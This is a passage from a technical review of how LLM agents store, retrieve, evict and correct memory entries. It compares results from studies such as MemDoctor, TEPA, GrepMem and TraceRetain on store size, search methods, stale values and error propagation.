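A small store can still fill up with irrelevant information. One question asked where a software company had its headquarters, and identified the company only as a former employer of Sachin Warrier. By step 60, the model had already collected many irrelevant facts. At step 289, it found a relevant fact and added it to the end of its note, but the note was full and the length limit cut the fact off. The model later shortened the note and stored a second relevant fact at step 433, but it had already lost the first and answered incorrectly.

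A longer note or a better eviction rule would have saved that fact, so store size is hard to judge separately from what the agent writes. A small store can be enough if the agent records only what it needs, but an agent that records everything will eventually fill any fixed-size store.

### How many entries to read

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* offers the most direct evidence that the best amount differs between models. It concerns lessons carried between tasks. Agents practised on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps for things like email, payments and shopping, and wrote short guidelines about what to do differently. They then attempted 168 new tasks with some or all of the guidelines in the prompt:

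| Model | Guidelines in the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 39.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 53.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29 | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 51.2% |

Repeated runs of the same setup vary, so the study treats gaps of fewer than about five tasks as noise. The individual increases for DeepSeek-V3.2 are small, at two to six tasks each, but they total 16. gpt-oss-120b scored seven tasks higher with about 29 guidelines than with 199.

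In the gpt-oss agent's best setting, the store still held all 199 guidelines, but the harness showed the agent only some of them. It always included a core of frequently learned guidelines and added others from practice tasks similar to the current one. This is evidence for showing the agent fewer guidelines at a time, but not for deleting the rest.

Deleting the rare guidelines would probably have hurt DeepSeek-V3.2's performance. Of its 191 guidelines, 144 came from lessons that the agent had written only once. When a model compressed all 191 into 12 general rules, the rules read well but produced less than a third of the full set's improvement. However, the full set raised token use per task by 78%, compared with 27% for the 47 most frequently learned guidelines.

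The study offers some support for the idea that strong models can ignore irrelevant entries and weak ones can't, but each model also wrote its own guidelines. Those from gpt-oss-120b may have been worse, in which case any model using them would have done better with fewer. Other models don't fit a simple ranking by ability either. Gemma-4-31B started at 63.4%, well above gpt-oss-120b, and gained only 1.2 points from all 87 of its guidelines. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without its 72 guidelines. The experimenters also compared settings on the test tasks themselves, which favours settings that did well by chance.

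Reading more entries usually helps a system answer questions about stored facts, up to a point. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on questions about 20 synthetic patients, each with about 100 conversations with a doctor. Most systems improved as they returned more entries per question. One of them, LightMem, improved between 2 and 10 entries but declined at 20, perhaps because plausible but irrelevant entries drew the model's attention away from the key facts.

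Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested ordinary search as a comparison for MemAgent. A model with 14 billion parameters received the 2, 4, 6 or 8 passages that best matched the question:

| Length of text searched | 2 passages | 4 passages | 6 passages | 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | 57.0% | 66.4% | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| 448,000 tokens | 52.3% | 66.4% | 73.4% | 77.3% |
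| 3.5 million tokens | 48.4% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

The only decline, in the last row, is two questions out of 128. The gains from 2 to 6 passages are large because many questions need more than one fact, and a search that returns only two passages has to rank both facts at the very top.

A read from the buffer can still be too large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave models lessons from previously solved problems. As a 7-billion-parameter model received more lessons, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose to a peak and then declined. By 20 lessons, accuracy was below the peak, and the drop was larger on the harder of two problem sets. The model answered single questions without tools, so the best number of lessons may be different for an agent.

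The content of entries can matter more than their number. In another of their tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 received a single lesson before each competition problem. Its score rose from 55.0% to 61.7% when the lesson was a summary of a useful method, and fell to 43.3% when it was a full worked solution. The entire prompt with the worked solution was under 1,000 tokens, so length probably doesn't explain the drop.

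Irrelevant lessons can sometimes help. Zhang and colleagues told the 7-billion-parameter model to reason in very short drafts on a set of 500 maths problems. It scored 43.0% without lessons, 50.2% with randomly chosen lessons and 56.2% with well-matched ones. The random lessons may have helped by showing the model how to lay out a solution. Lessons may also have encouraged it to reason for longer. On a similar set of problems, it wrote about 460 tokens per answer with matched lessons and 100 without any.

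### Which extra entries cause errors

In the invented example, all extra entries are equally distracting. In practice, an unrelated fact, a near-duplicate and an old value of the same item have different effects.

Wang and colleagues tested the first two by adding about 200 conversations to each patient's record. Some were general questions, such as how to avoid seasonal flu. In others, the patient asked about a relative, for instance a father with high blood pressure. All the systems below used GPT-5.1:

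| System | Patient's own conversations | With the extra conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 51.6% | 38.8% |
| Search over the original text | 42.2% | 40.8% |
| Letta, which grew out of MemGPT | 51.2% | 41.6% |
| A-Mem, which stores structured notes | 44.8% | 29.3% |

Adding extra conversations lowered the score by 12.8 points when the model was given the whole history, but by only 1.4 points when it used a plain search by meaning. The search returned five passages however large the store became, so the model never saw most of the extra text. But the search started from a lower score because it often missed relevant passages even without the extra conversations.

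A-Mem lost 15.6 points, more than the agent that read everything. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra conversations can also distort a system's decisions about what to keep in its notes. Changing the read size cannot recover a fact that the agent never wrote down.

Near-duplicate entries waste space in search results. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* gives the example of an agent that discovers the same rule about fetching results page by page in five tasks and records it each time. If a search returns five entries, those copies can fill all five places. The study's system merges near-duplicates before any search, which reduced 290 lessons to 191 guidelines for DeepSeek-V3.2.

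Old values are a harder problem because they match the query as well as the current one does. Suppose the supplier agent checks supplier 7's price ten times and appends each price as a new entry. All ten entries fit the query "supplier 7 price" equally well. If the search ignores dates and returns five of them, the current price is among them only half the time. In general, with *u* versions of a value and a read size of *R*, the chance is

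$$P(\text{current value returned}) = \frac{R}{u}, \qquad R \le u$$

Raising the read size to ten guarantees that the model gets the current price, but also gives it nine outdated ones. Language models have a weakness similar to what psychologists call proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. In the lookup tests on small models described earlier, a single competing value did far more harm than neutral filler.

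The agent can avoid this by replacing the old price instead of appending the new one, but some questions need the earlier values too. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a patient's fasting blood glucose rises from 7.2 to 9.8 mmol/L within a few days. The latest number describes the patient's current state, but a doctor who wants to know whether the treatment is working needs both. On questions about the latest state or how it had changed, the agent with the whole history scored 76.6% before the extra conversations, and the plain search scored 55.0%. Dated entries would let an agent keep old values without presenting them as current.

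The invented model can allow for these differences by counting unrelated entries and old values separately. Let *n* be the number of unrelated entries and *v* the number of old values of the needed item, with invented constants of 2,000 and 20:

$$P(\text{used correctly}) = e^{-(n/2000 \,+\, v/20)}$$

The model uses the fact correctly 95% of the time when the buffer holds 100 unrelated entries and no old prices, but only 61% of the time when it holds ten old prices and no unrelated entries, even though the second buffer is about a tenth of the size. An agent with the smaller buffer would gain more from marking or removing the old prices than from any change in buffer capacity.

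## Which results should be kept, and how are they found again?

An agent can safely remove an old price once a newer one has replaced it. Most entries are never replaced, so an agent with a full buffer has to guess which ones it will need. Suppose the supplier agent keeps prices and delivery times but drops the warranty terms. If the buyer later asks about warranties, the agent has to open all 20 pages again. It could instead have saved every page to a file outside its context window and then searched that file for "warranty".

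As explained earlier, a note of fixed length can't hold the answer to every later question. Shortening it again can only lose more information, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). A complete log with a search tool avoids this loss, as Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues point out in *You don't need long context* (2026). But the agent has to search the log at the right moment and with the right words.

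### Scoring entries for eviction

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) compared eviction rules for records carried from one task to the next. An agent using gpt-5-mini worked through a series of household tasks in AlfWorld. After each task, it stored a record of the task, the actions it took and whether it succeeded. Before each new task, it read the five records that best matched the new task's description. One store had no size limit, and the others held up to 50 records.

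Reddy's system, TraceRetain, gives each record a score and evicts the lowest-scoring one when the store is full:

$$s_i = \sum_j w_j f_{ij}$$

Here *f*ᵢⱼ is the value of feature *j* for record *i*, and *w*ⱼ is that feature's weight. The features include whether the task succeeded, how few steps it took, how old the record is, how often the agent has read it, how much it repeats other records, and whether later tasks went well after the agent read it. Reddy set the weights by hand for one version of TraceRetain. For the other, a search program tried many sets of weights on 20 tasks and kept the best.

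Reddy then repeated the test with noise. After each real record, the experiment added three false ones with the same task description but a failed attempt. "Relevant" in the table is the share of retrieved records that came from a successful attempt at the same or a closely related task:

| Store | Solved of 100, clean (mean of two runs) | Solved of 200, clean | Solved of 100, noisy | Relevant, clean → noisy |
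|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 182 | 88 | – |
| Unlimited | 97.5 | 192 | 95 | 20.2% → 12.4% |
| 50 records, drop the oldest | 96.0 | 190 | 94 | 15.8% → 3.8% |
| 50 records, hand-set score | 97.5 | 190 | 96 | 16.1% → 15.4% |
| 50 records, tuned score | 96.0 | 192 | 97 | 16.9% → 16.6% |

On clean data, a store of 50 records did as well as an unlimited one, and the eviction rule hardly mattered. In one of the two runs, evicting records at random did as well as the hand-set score. The agent solved most tasks without any memory, so the choice of rule could make little difference. It also succeeded at nearly everything it tried, so the store held few bad records to remove.

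With noise, the unlimited store grew to 400 records, of which 300 were false. The false records had the same descriptions as the real ones, so a search by description could not separate them. Dropping the oldest records left only the last 50 writes, which covered 12 or 13 tasks. The scoring rules removed failed and repetitive records first, so the share of relevant records barely changed.

The number of tasks solved differed much less, from 94 to 97 in a single run, and that difference could be due to chance. Reddy also warns that the noise favoured the tuned rule, because the false records were built around the features its weights had been selected to penalise. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule would work on other kinds of bad record, such as a successful attempt that the agent described wrongly.

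Rules like these may not work for facts within a single task. A price has no record of success or failure, and the supplier agent may not read any of its 20 prices until it compares them at the end. A rule that deletes rarely read entries could remove the cheapest offer before then.

### When a search misses a stored fact

A stored fact is useful only if the search returns it. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, tested facts stored within one conversation. A user planning a trip stated five lasting constraints, such as being vegetarian, in the first three of six turns, and finally asked the agent to list them all. By then, the constraints had left the agent's window, which held only the last four messages.

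Without a memory store, four models from gpt-5-nano to gpt-5.5 recalled none of the five constraints in any run, even when told that their context window was short. With tools for saving and recalling facts, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of them on average.

The store never lost a fact, but the agents searched it only once, at the end, and that search returned at most eight entries. The agents could not see their earlier saves, so they saved the same constraint up to four times in different words. They also saved incidental details. Duplicates took up some of the eight places and pushed other constraints out. In all 20 runs, the agent listed exactly the constraints that the search returned. All 18 missing constraints came from runs in which the store held more than ten entries.

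Khan and Lipizzi fixed this by adding a program that looked up the most similar existing entry before each save and skipped the save if the similarity was 0.70 or higher. In the earlier runs, statements of different constraints had never scored above 0.496. With this check, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, and 18 of 20 runs were perfect. The program blocked 109 duplicates and no new constraint. In one of the two imperfect runs, the agent never saved a constraint. In the other, pairs such as "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is vegetarian" fell below the threshold, so both versions took up space.

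A larger read might have worked just as well. No store held more than 17 entries, so a search that returned 17 would have found everything, but the experiment did not vary the read size. The check for similar entries could also do harm when facts change, though the constraints in this test never did. "Supplier 7: $4.10" and "Supplier 7: $4.35" are almost the same text, so a program that skips similar entries might discard the new price and keep the old one.

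The fairest comparison for a store is an agent that has none and restates every constraint at the end of each reply. This agent recalled all five constraints in all 20 runs, slightly better than the agent whose store had the duplicate check. At list prices, restating cost 1.06 to 1.50 times as much as the agent with no memory, and the store without the duplicate check cost 0.86 to 1.83 times as much. These results give little reason to build a store for a handful of facts in a short conversation.

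In conversations of 25 turns, the restating agent still recalled everything, but it cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as an agent with no memory, compared with 1.00 to 1.26 times for the store with the check. The restating agent writes out every fact again in every reply, which adds to its cost. The gap should widen with more facts, but Khan and Lipizzi varied only the number of turns. Khan developed the storage software used in the test.

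They also used duplicate checking to stop repeated actions. An agent sorted 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded copies of earlier ones, and a program checked the store before each investigation. When every check ran, the agent repeated none of the 12 investigations. When lookups exceeded a set time limit and no check ran, it repeated an average of 7.2. Showing the agent the store's contents at the start of each turn reduced this to about 0.5, so checking before every investigation was only slightly better.

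### Updating an entry or adding another

How a memory store handles changed facts can matter more than how much it keeps. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on facts carried between sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user gave a value in one session, such as an agreed refund, and revised it in a later one. The agent then had to use its tools to act on the latest value, and it never succeeded without memory.

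These are the success rates on the hardest tasks with gpt-4.1-mini:

| Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record cut to length | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary written by a model | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Search by meaning | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| List of facts, updated in place | 95% | 75% | 100% |

The summary and the truncated record are both running notes of limited size, but they gave opposite results. Truncation dropped facts the agent needed. The model rewrote its summary after every session, so new values replaced old ones. Semantic search returned old and new values together without marking which were current. Combining the search with the list of facts did worse than the list alone because the search brought the old values back.

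The pattern held when Mishra and Mishra ran gpt-4.1-mini three more times and tried two other models as the agent. With the three new gpt-4.1-mini runs averaged, the summary scored between 80% and 100% on the hardest tasks with every model, while search by meaning scored between 30% and 95%. But on customer-support tasks that needed several facts at once, the summary scored 30%, compared with 80% for the list of facts. When a model, rather than hand-written rules, chose which facts to store in the list, success on IT tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%.

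Even when the search returned the right value, the agent often failed to use it. In the hardest tasks, the search results included the latest value 55 times, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those cases. The automatic check misses some cases in which the agent reformatted the value, so the true number may be somewhat higher than 30. No eviction rule or search method can fix this kind of failure.

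### Keeping the whole history as text

Mishra and Mishra's summaries needed to preserve only a few important facts. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tested an agent on streams of thousands of records, any of which could be the subject of a question. In its system, GrepMem, the harness adds every message, tool call, tool result and summary to a plain text log and never deletes anything. When the context approaches its limit of about 32,000 tokens, the agent writes a summary and continues from the summary and the original task.

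After the first summary, the agent can also search the log with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the text to find. For example, `supplier.?7.*warranty` finds lines that contain "supplier 7" or "supplier-7" followed later by "warranty". The tool returns ten matching lines at a time by default, each with its neighbouring lines, or it can just count the matches. GrepMem needs no database or index, and nobody has to decide in advance what might be useful.

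Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with each of several kinds of memory, using the same 4,000 practice tasks. They rewarded only correct final answers, so the model had to learn from that reward when to search, what to search for and what to put in its summaries. About 15% of these tasks were synthetic streams like those in ContextBench, one of the tests. In ContextBench, the agent receives a stream of 33,000 to 968,000 tokens and then answers 24 questions. Some ask for the exact value stored under a key, and others ask it to find or count lines in a service log. In another test, the agent received three hard research questions at the start and had to answer them all at the end.

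The arrows show accuracy before and after training:

| Memory | ContextBench, exact values | ContextBench, log questions | Three research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 10.9% → 13.9% | 6.6% → 6.6% | 45.2% → 38.1% |
| Old tool results hidden | 13.3% → 20.7% | 5.5% → 6.6% | 18.6% → 34.8% |
| MemGPT-style store | 95.8% → 99.9% | 48.9% → 50.0% | 34.4% → 39.9% |
| GrepMem | 93.9% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 95.3% | 40.9% → 46.9% |

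After training, GrepMem scored 95% to 97% on ContextBench, while the methods that discarded text scored at most 21%. Most of this advantage came from having the full log, since GrepMem already scored 94% and 75% before training. The MemGPT-style agent, which could also search its complete history, did just as well on exact values but much worse on log questions, perhaps because its search returned whole messages, five at a time, and could not count matching lines.

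The research questions give weaker evidence. After training, GrepMem leads summaries by 8.8 points, partly because training made the summary-only agent worse. Before training, summaries alone scored 45.2% and GrepMem 40.9%. Their best results differ by only 1.7 points.

GrepMem scored 46.1% on questions about recorded runs of other agents, and summaries scored 45.2%. This difference could be due to chance, and GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens. Many of the questions were about why something had happened or what had changed, which a summary can preserve. The log was most useful when a question required an exact detail that no summary would have room for.

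### Searching by words or by meaning

A pattern search finds only the words the agent searches for. If supplier 7's page says "guaranteed for two years", a search for "warranty" misses that line. A search by meaning would probably find it, but might also return similar text about other suppliers.

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared pattern search with search by meaning on 116 questions about long records of past conversations. When the results went straight into the agent's context, pattern search did better with all ten combinations of model and harness. In the closest case, agents answered 76.7% of questions correctly with pattern search and 75.0% with search by meaning. In the widest, the figures were 86.2% and 62.9%. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, search by meaning did better with five of the ten combinations. GPT-5.4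 in Codex, using pattern search, fell from 93.1% with results in context to 55.2% with results in a file.

The harness mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with pattern search in one harness and 76.7% in another. The higher-scoring harness gave the agent the 15 closest matches by meaning before it began, even in the pattern-search tests, so its pattern-search scores partly reflect search by meaning.

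*LMEB* (2026) also found that an agent using pattern search ranked stored memories better than a standard search by meaning, by 5 to 8 points out of 100. But the agent used a much larger model and up to 16 turns per question. It could try another word when its first search failed, though each new attempt required another model call.

Frontier models can search text files well without special training. Belcak and colleagues tested models on questions about document sets averaging about 100,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 65% of the questions correctly with the full text in its prompt and 84% when it searched the files and read short passages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% with the full text and 83% when searching. Some of Opus's gain may have come from extra reasoning, since it wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when searching and fewer than 500 when given the full text.

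### Why a saved history did not help coding agents

GrepMem's results seem to conflict with the compaction experiments described earlier, in which frontier coding agents did no better when they could open a saved copy of their full history. The coding agents most likely didn't need the copy because they could already reread their files on disk. Those files also showed the current code, whereas an old log might show a version the agent had since changed. A record from a ContextBench stream existed only in the agent's history, so an agent without the log could not look it up again.

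*CompAct-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation. It measured how well agents continued a task after their history was shortened at successive points. Agents did worse when the shortening came later in search tasks but better when it came later in coding tasks, even though the history grew in both. A coding agent leaves much of its progress in the files it edits, while a search agent may have its findings only in its context. Similarly, when every agent could search the original source directly, GrepMem scored only slightly higher than summaries alone (46.3% versus 45.5%).

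The tasks also differed in how easily the agent could tell that it needed to search. A ContextBench question names a key or describes the log lines to find, so the agent knows both that it should search and what to search for. A coding agent continuing from a summary may not notice that a detail is missing. *CliffCompaction* (2026) counted how often coding agents reopened files after their history was shortened. When the harness removed old tool results, the agents reopened files 3.8 to 5.0 more times per task than with a full history. When a summary replaced the history, they reopened files only 2.4 more times. The summary seems to have made them less likely to check the source.

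Scale may also matter. GrepMem had a much smaller window and shortened its history about 25 times in each set of research questions. Training is a less likely explanation for the ContextBench results, because GrepMem did well there without training. No experiment has yet tested the same agent on both kinds of task with and without a log.

### Labels for what the agent has put away

An agent is more likely to look something up if it can see that the information exists. In *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent stores full tool results under short labels and keeps a list of those labels in view, each with a brief description. The supplier agent's list might include `supplier-07-page`, described as "price, warranty, notice that production ends in March". The agent can fetch the page by its exact label, without guessing which words the page contains.

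The agent in the experiment used a 30-billion-parameter model and stored results within a single household task. Training raised its success rate from 24.2% to 85.6%, and the trained agent read from the store six or seven times per task, up from about once. The experimenters had changed the tasks to make reading necessary. The agent could look around for objects only once, and the harness cut its summary to 300 tokens, so it often had to fetch the objects' locations from the store. The result shows that training can teach an agent to go back to its records. The study compared the agent only with its untrained self, so it does not show whether labels work better than a searchable log.

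## What happens when a stored result is wrong or out of date?

An agent can find the entry it needs and still fail because the entry is wrong. Suppose the supplier agent needs all 20 of its entries, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If the agent checks its entries and corrects half the errors, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

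Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a task an agent can manage. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single error ruins the task, the chance of finishing falls to *s* after

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. The chance falls to 50% after about 34 steps when *p* is 98%, and after about 69 when it is 99%. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete.

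These figures assume that errors are independent, but an agent often derives one entry from another. If each entry is a running total that adds one cost to the previous entry, an error in entry 7 carries through to entry 20. The chance that all 20 are right is still 67%, but the expected number of wrong entries rises from 0.4 to 3.7. If the agent instead converts 20 foreign prices using one stored exchange rate, and only the rate can be wrong, all 20 prices are right 98% of the time and all 20 are wrong the other 2%. Comparing the prices would not expose the error, because they would all be wrong by the same factor.

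The task also affects which errors matter. An agent looking for the cheapest offer picks the lowest price in its buffer, so it is more likely to act on a price that is wrongly low than on one that is wrongly high.

### How a wrong entry survives

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory and traced their effects on its answers. The agent held long conversations with text and images over several sessions. It wrote a record after each turn, merged similar records, and retrieved a few of them to answer each question.

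The experimenters chose questions the agent could answer correctly. In 133 cases, they rewrote the relevant records to give a plausible wrong value. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. The agent then processed the rest of the conversation and answered again.

The agent answered 45% of the questions wrongly after the false edits and 2% after the control edits, a difference of 43 percentage points (95% interval 35 to 53). Later merges rarely removed the false values, and 80% were still in memory at the end of the conversation. Of the wrong answers, 97% quoted an altered record as evidence, so checking only whether the memory supported an answer would have missed nearly all of the errors.

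Removing a fact raised the failure rate by 25 points, less than changing it did. False values raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory held the fact, but by only 10 when another record or a saved image did. A second record does not reduce the harm if the agent copied it from the first.

An agent can correct an entry by going back to its recorded source. In Jiang and colleagues' system, every record keeps a link to the turns it came from. After answering, the model looks for each fact it needed in the retrieved records, then in the rest of the memory, and then in earlier versions of the records. If it decides that a record was wrong from the start, it rewrites the record from the original turns.

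A smaller version of the agent used this procedure on 1,711 questions without being told which of its answers were wrong. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but changed 44 of 1,244 right answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. The procedure also required extra model calls for every question. Without outside feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with planted false values, because all versions of the record agreed.

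The supplier agent could add a page address and a date to each entry. At about 10 tokens each, these would increase its store from 800 to 1,000 tokens. Reopening the pages to check the entries would use more tokens than that increase.

### Repairing the memory and the conversation

A mistake can affect later steps without passing through the memory. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated two ways a wrong reply can spread in 15-turn conversations between a simulated user and a model with 7 billion parameters. The model might store the reply and read it back later, or the user might believe it and ask a question that assumes it is true.

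At turn 3, the experimenters prepared a correct reply and a wrong one that differed in a single fact. They ran each conversation four ways, sending the wrong reply to the memory, to the simulated user, to both or to neither. They kept only conversations in which the memory stored the error when it received the wrong reply, so the results describe how errors spread, not how often they occur.

When the error entered through both the memory and the user's questions, Qwen2.5-7B's next reply relied on it 58 percentage points more often than in the clean conversation. Twelve turns later, the difference was 4 points. The error lasted longer in the memory than in the replies, and a direct question about the fact could still lead the model to repeat the error after it had stopped mentioning it. Errors generally had longer-lasting effects when they entered through the memory than when they entered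 through the user's questions.

In a further test, the experimenters repaired the conversation three turns after the error. Restoring only the dialogue removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring only the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. These repairs put back a clean state, but a working agent would have to find the error and work out what the clean state should be.

A wrong result can affect a tool-using agent's next search or plan even when there is no user to mislead. If the supplier agent corrects supplier 7's price in its buffer, it should also revise any shortlist in its recent history that used the old price.

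The form of the buffer affects how long an error lasts. An error gradually faded when the model rewrote a single note after every turn, but stayed when the model stored each turn as a separate entry. Rewriting can therefore lose wrong details as well as correct ones.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar problem in a much longer task, playing Pokémon. False statements about the state of the game got into Gemini's summaries and its list of goals. The model then pursued impossible goals, and the false statements often took a very long time to clear. It also spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in a remake of the game. These observations come from a few playthroughs, with no comparison run using correct notes.

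### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

The opening calculation also assumes a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to many common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Models that answered without reasoning first became less accurate as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. To find out why, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models performed well after 100 turns of correct history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors.

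Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which they could ignore because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in context. An agent whose harness has cleared its tool results may have to rely on its notes.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly reports that inserting blocks of text into the history did far more harm to a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step than to work that needed only the current step.

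Reasoning gives less protection when the mistake is a full attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed reasoning models a wrong solution and told them to check it before writing their own. These are averages over four small sets of hard competition problems:

| Model | No earlier attempt shown | One wrong attempt shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
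| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two strongest models performed only slightly worse, and with so few problems, the difference could be due to chance. The performance of open models fell much more. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance fell by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. More than three quarters of the wrong multiple-choice answers repeated a mistake already in the context.

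Cheng and colleagues also tested prompts that labelled the earlier attempt as wrong, and accuracy still fell on most benchmarks. A failed calculation kept in an agent's buffer may therefore still mislead the agent, even when it is labelled "wrong". Replacing the calculation with a short note that the approach failed, as MemoBrain does, removes most of the misleading text but also discards any correct work. Filtering or rewriting the wrong attempts improved accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' tests but did not fully restore it.

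### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a wrong entry may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied this problem in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, using lessons carried between tasks. An agent reuses an error when it retrieves a faulty lesson and follows it. It reproduces the error when it draws the same lesson again from records of what it did while following the old one.

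Suppose the supplier agent stores the lesson "Suppliers give no discounts on small orders" and stops asking for them. Its later records contain no small-order discounts. If someone deletes the lesson and the agent reviews those records, it may well write the lesson again.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store only records of the agent's attempts and their outcomes, not the conclusions it drew from them. Before a new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or has a model turn them into advice, which it deletes afterwards. Old advice can still influence the agent through the records, especially as agents tend to imitate records they retrieve.

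They tested three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, with ten rounds of practice. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks with temporary advice, 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with stored lessons alone and 49.3% with both. A closer comparison generated advice in the same way but either discarded or stored it:

| Model and tasks | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
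|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Writing fresh advice takes an extra model call. The agent still made the fewest calls on average, partly because it often used the records directly.

This is good evidence against storing the advice in these settings, but weaker evidence that errors in stored lessons lead to errors in later ones. Wang and colleagues marked a lesson as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more often suspect when they came from records of tasks where the agent had retrieved a suspect lesson. But agents may retrieve some lessons mainly on hard tasks, in which case this method would mark good lessons as suspect too.

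Stored lessons can also hurt performance even when they are correct. When GPT-5.5 screened lessons before storage, success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored lessons. But adding the screened lessons to the agent with temporary advice lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, perhaps because a sound lesson from one task may not fit the next. Storing lessons can still help. The DeepSeek agent described earlier did best with all 191 of its guidelines.

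The same separation is useful within a single task. If the supplier agent stores prices and its shortlist as separate entries, it can rebuild the shortlist after a price changes. An agent that keeps only the shortlist would have to look up the prices again.

### When facts change

An entry that was right when the agent wrote it can later do as much harm as one that was wrong from the start. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts carried between tasks. In the main test, a simple program replaced the language model, so the results depended only on how the memory worked. The program chose a tool for each of 160 tasks and stored which tools succeeded. Partway through, the accepted tools changed without notice.

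While the rules were reversed, the program succeeded 21.0% of the time with a store that kept every entry active and 30.9% of the time with no memory. With TEPA, which retires contradicted entries, it succeeded 95.0% of the time. A version that ran real tools on real files gave nearly the same results.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which a store is worse than none. Let ξ be the chance that a read returns an outdated value, η the chance that the agent follows it, and *b* the benefit from entries that are still correct. The store does harm when

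$$\xi\eta > b$$

If a search returns an old price half the time and the agent uses it in 60% of those cases, old prices cause an error in 30% of reads. The remaining entries would have to raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points to make up for that.

TEPA files each entry under a key, such as "supplier 7 price", and counts the later observations that confirm or contradict it. With *s* confirmations and *f* contradictions, it estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

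$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

The system retires an entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with ten confirmations would survive 24 contradictions. The system therefore also retires an entry if fewer than 34% of its recent results were successes. Retired entries go to an archive, where people can inspect them, and the system can restore them if the facts change back.

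A simpler method, overwriting an old value with the newest one, did no better than keeping everything in the main test. The program stored only successful choices, so an outdated choice stayed in place until the program happened to find one that worked. But in a test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, where the text stated each new fact directly, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything. The supplier agent can replace an old price when it sees a new one, but it needs something like TEPA when it learns only that an old method has stopped working.

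Retiring entries depends on recognising which ones are about the same thing. With 20% of the keys in the main test corrupted, TEPA's success under reversed rules fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. TEPA also scored lower than the store that kept everything in small tests with DeepSeek. It scored 4% compared with 8% on questions that linked several facts, and 0% compared with 35% with the longest histories.

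Even a correct update helps only if the agent acts on it. In the file-lock test, Qwen3-8B often failed to do so when it had notes but did no new reasoning.

### When a stored answer can replace the work

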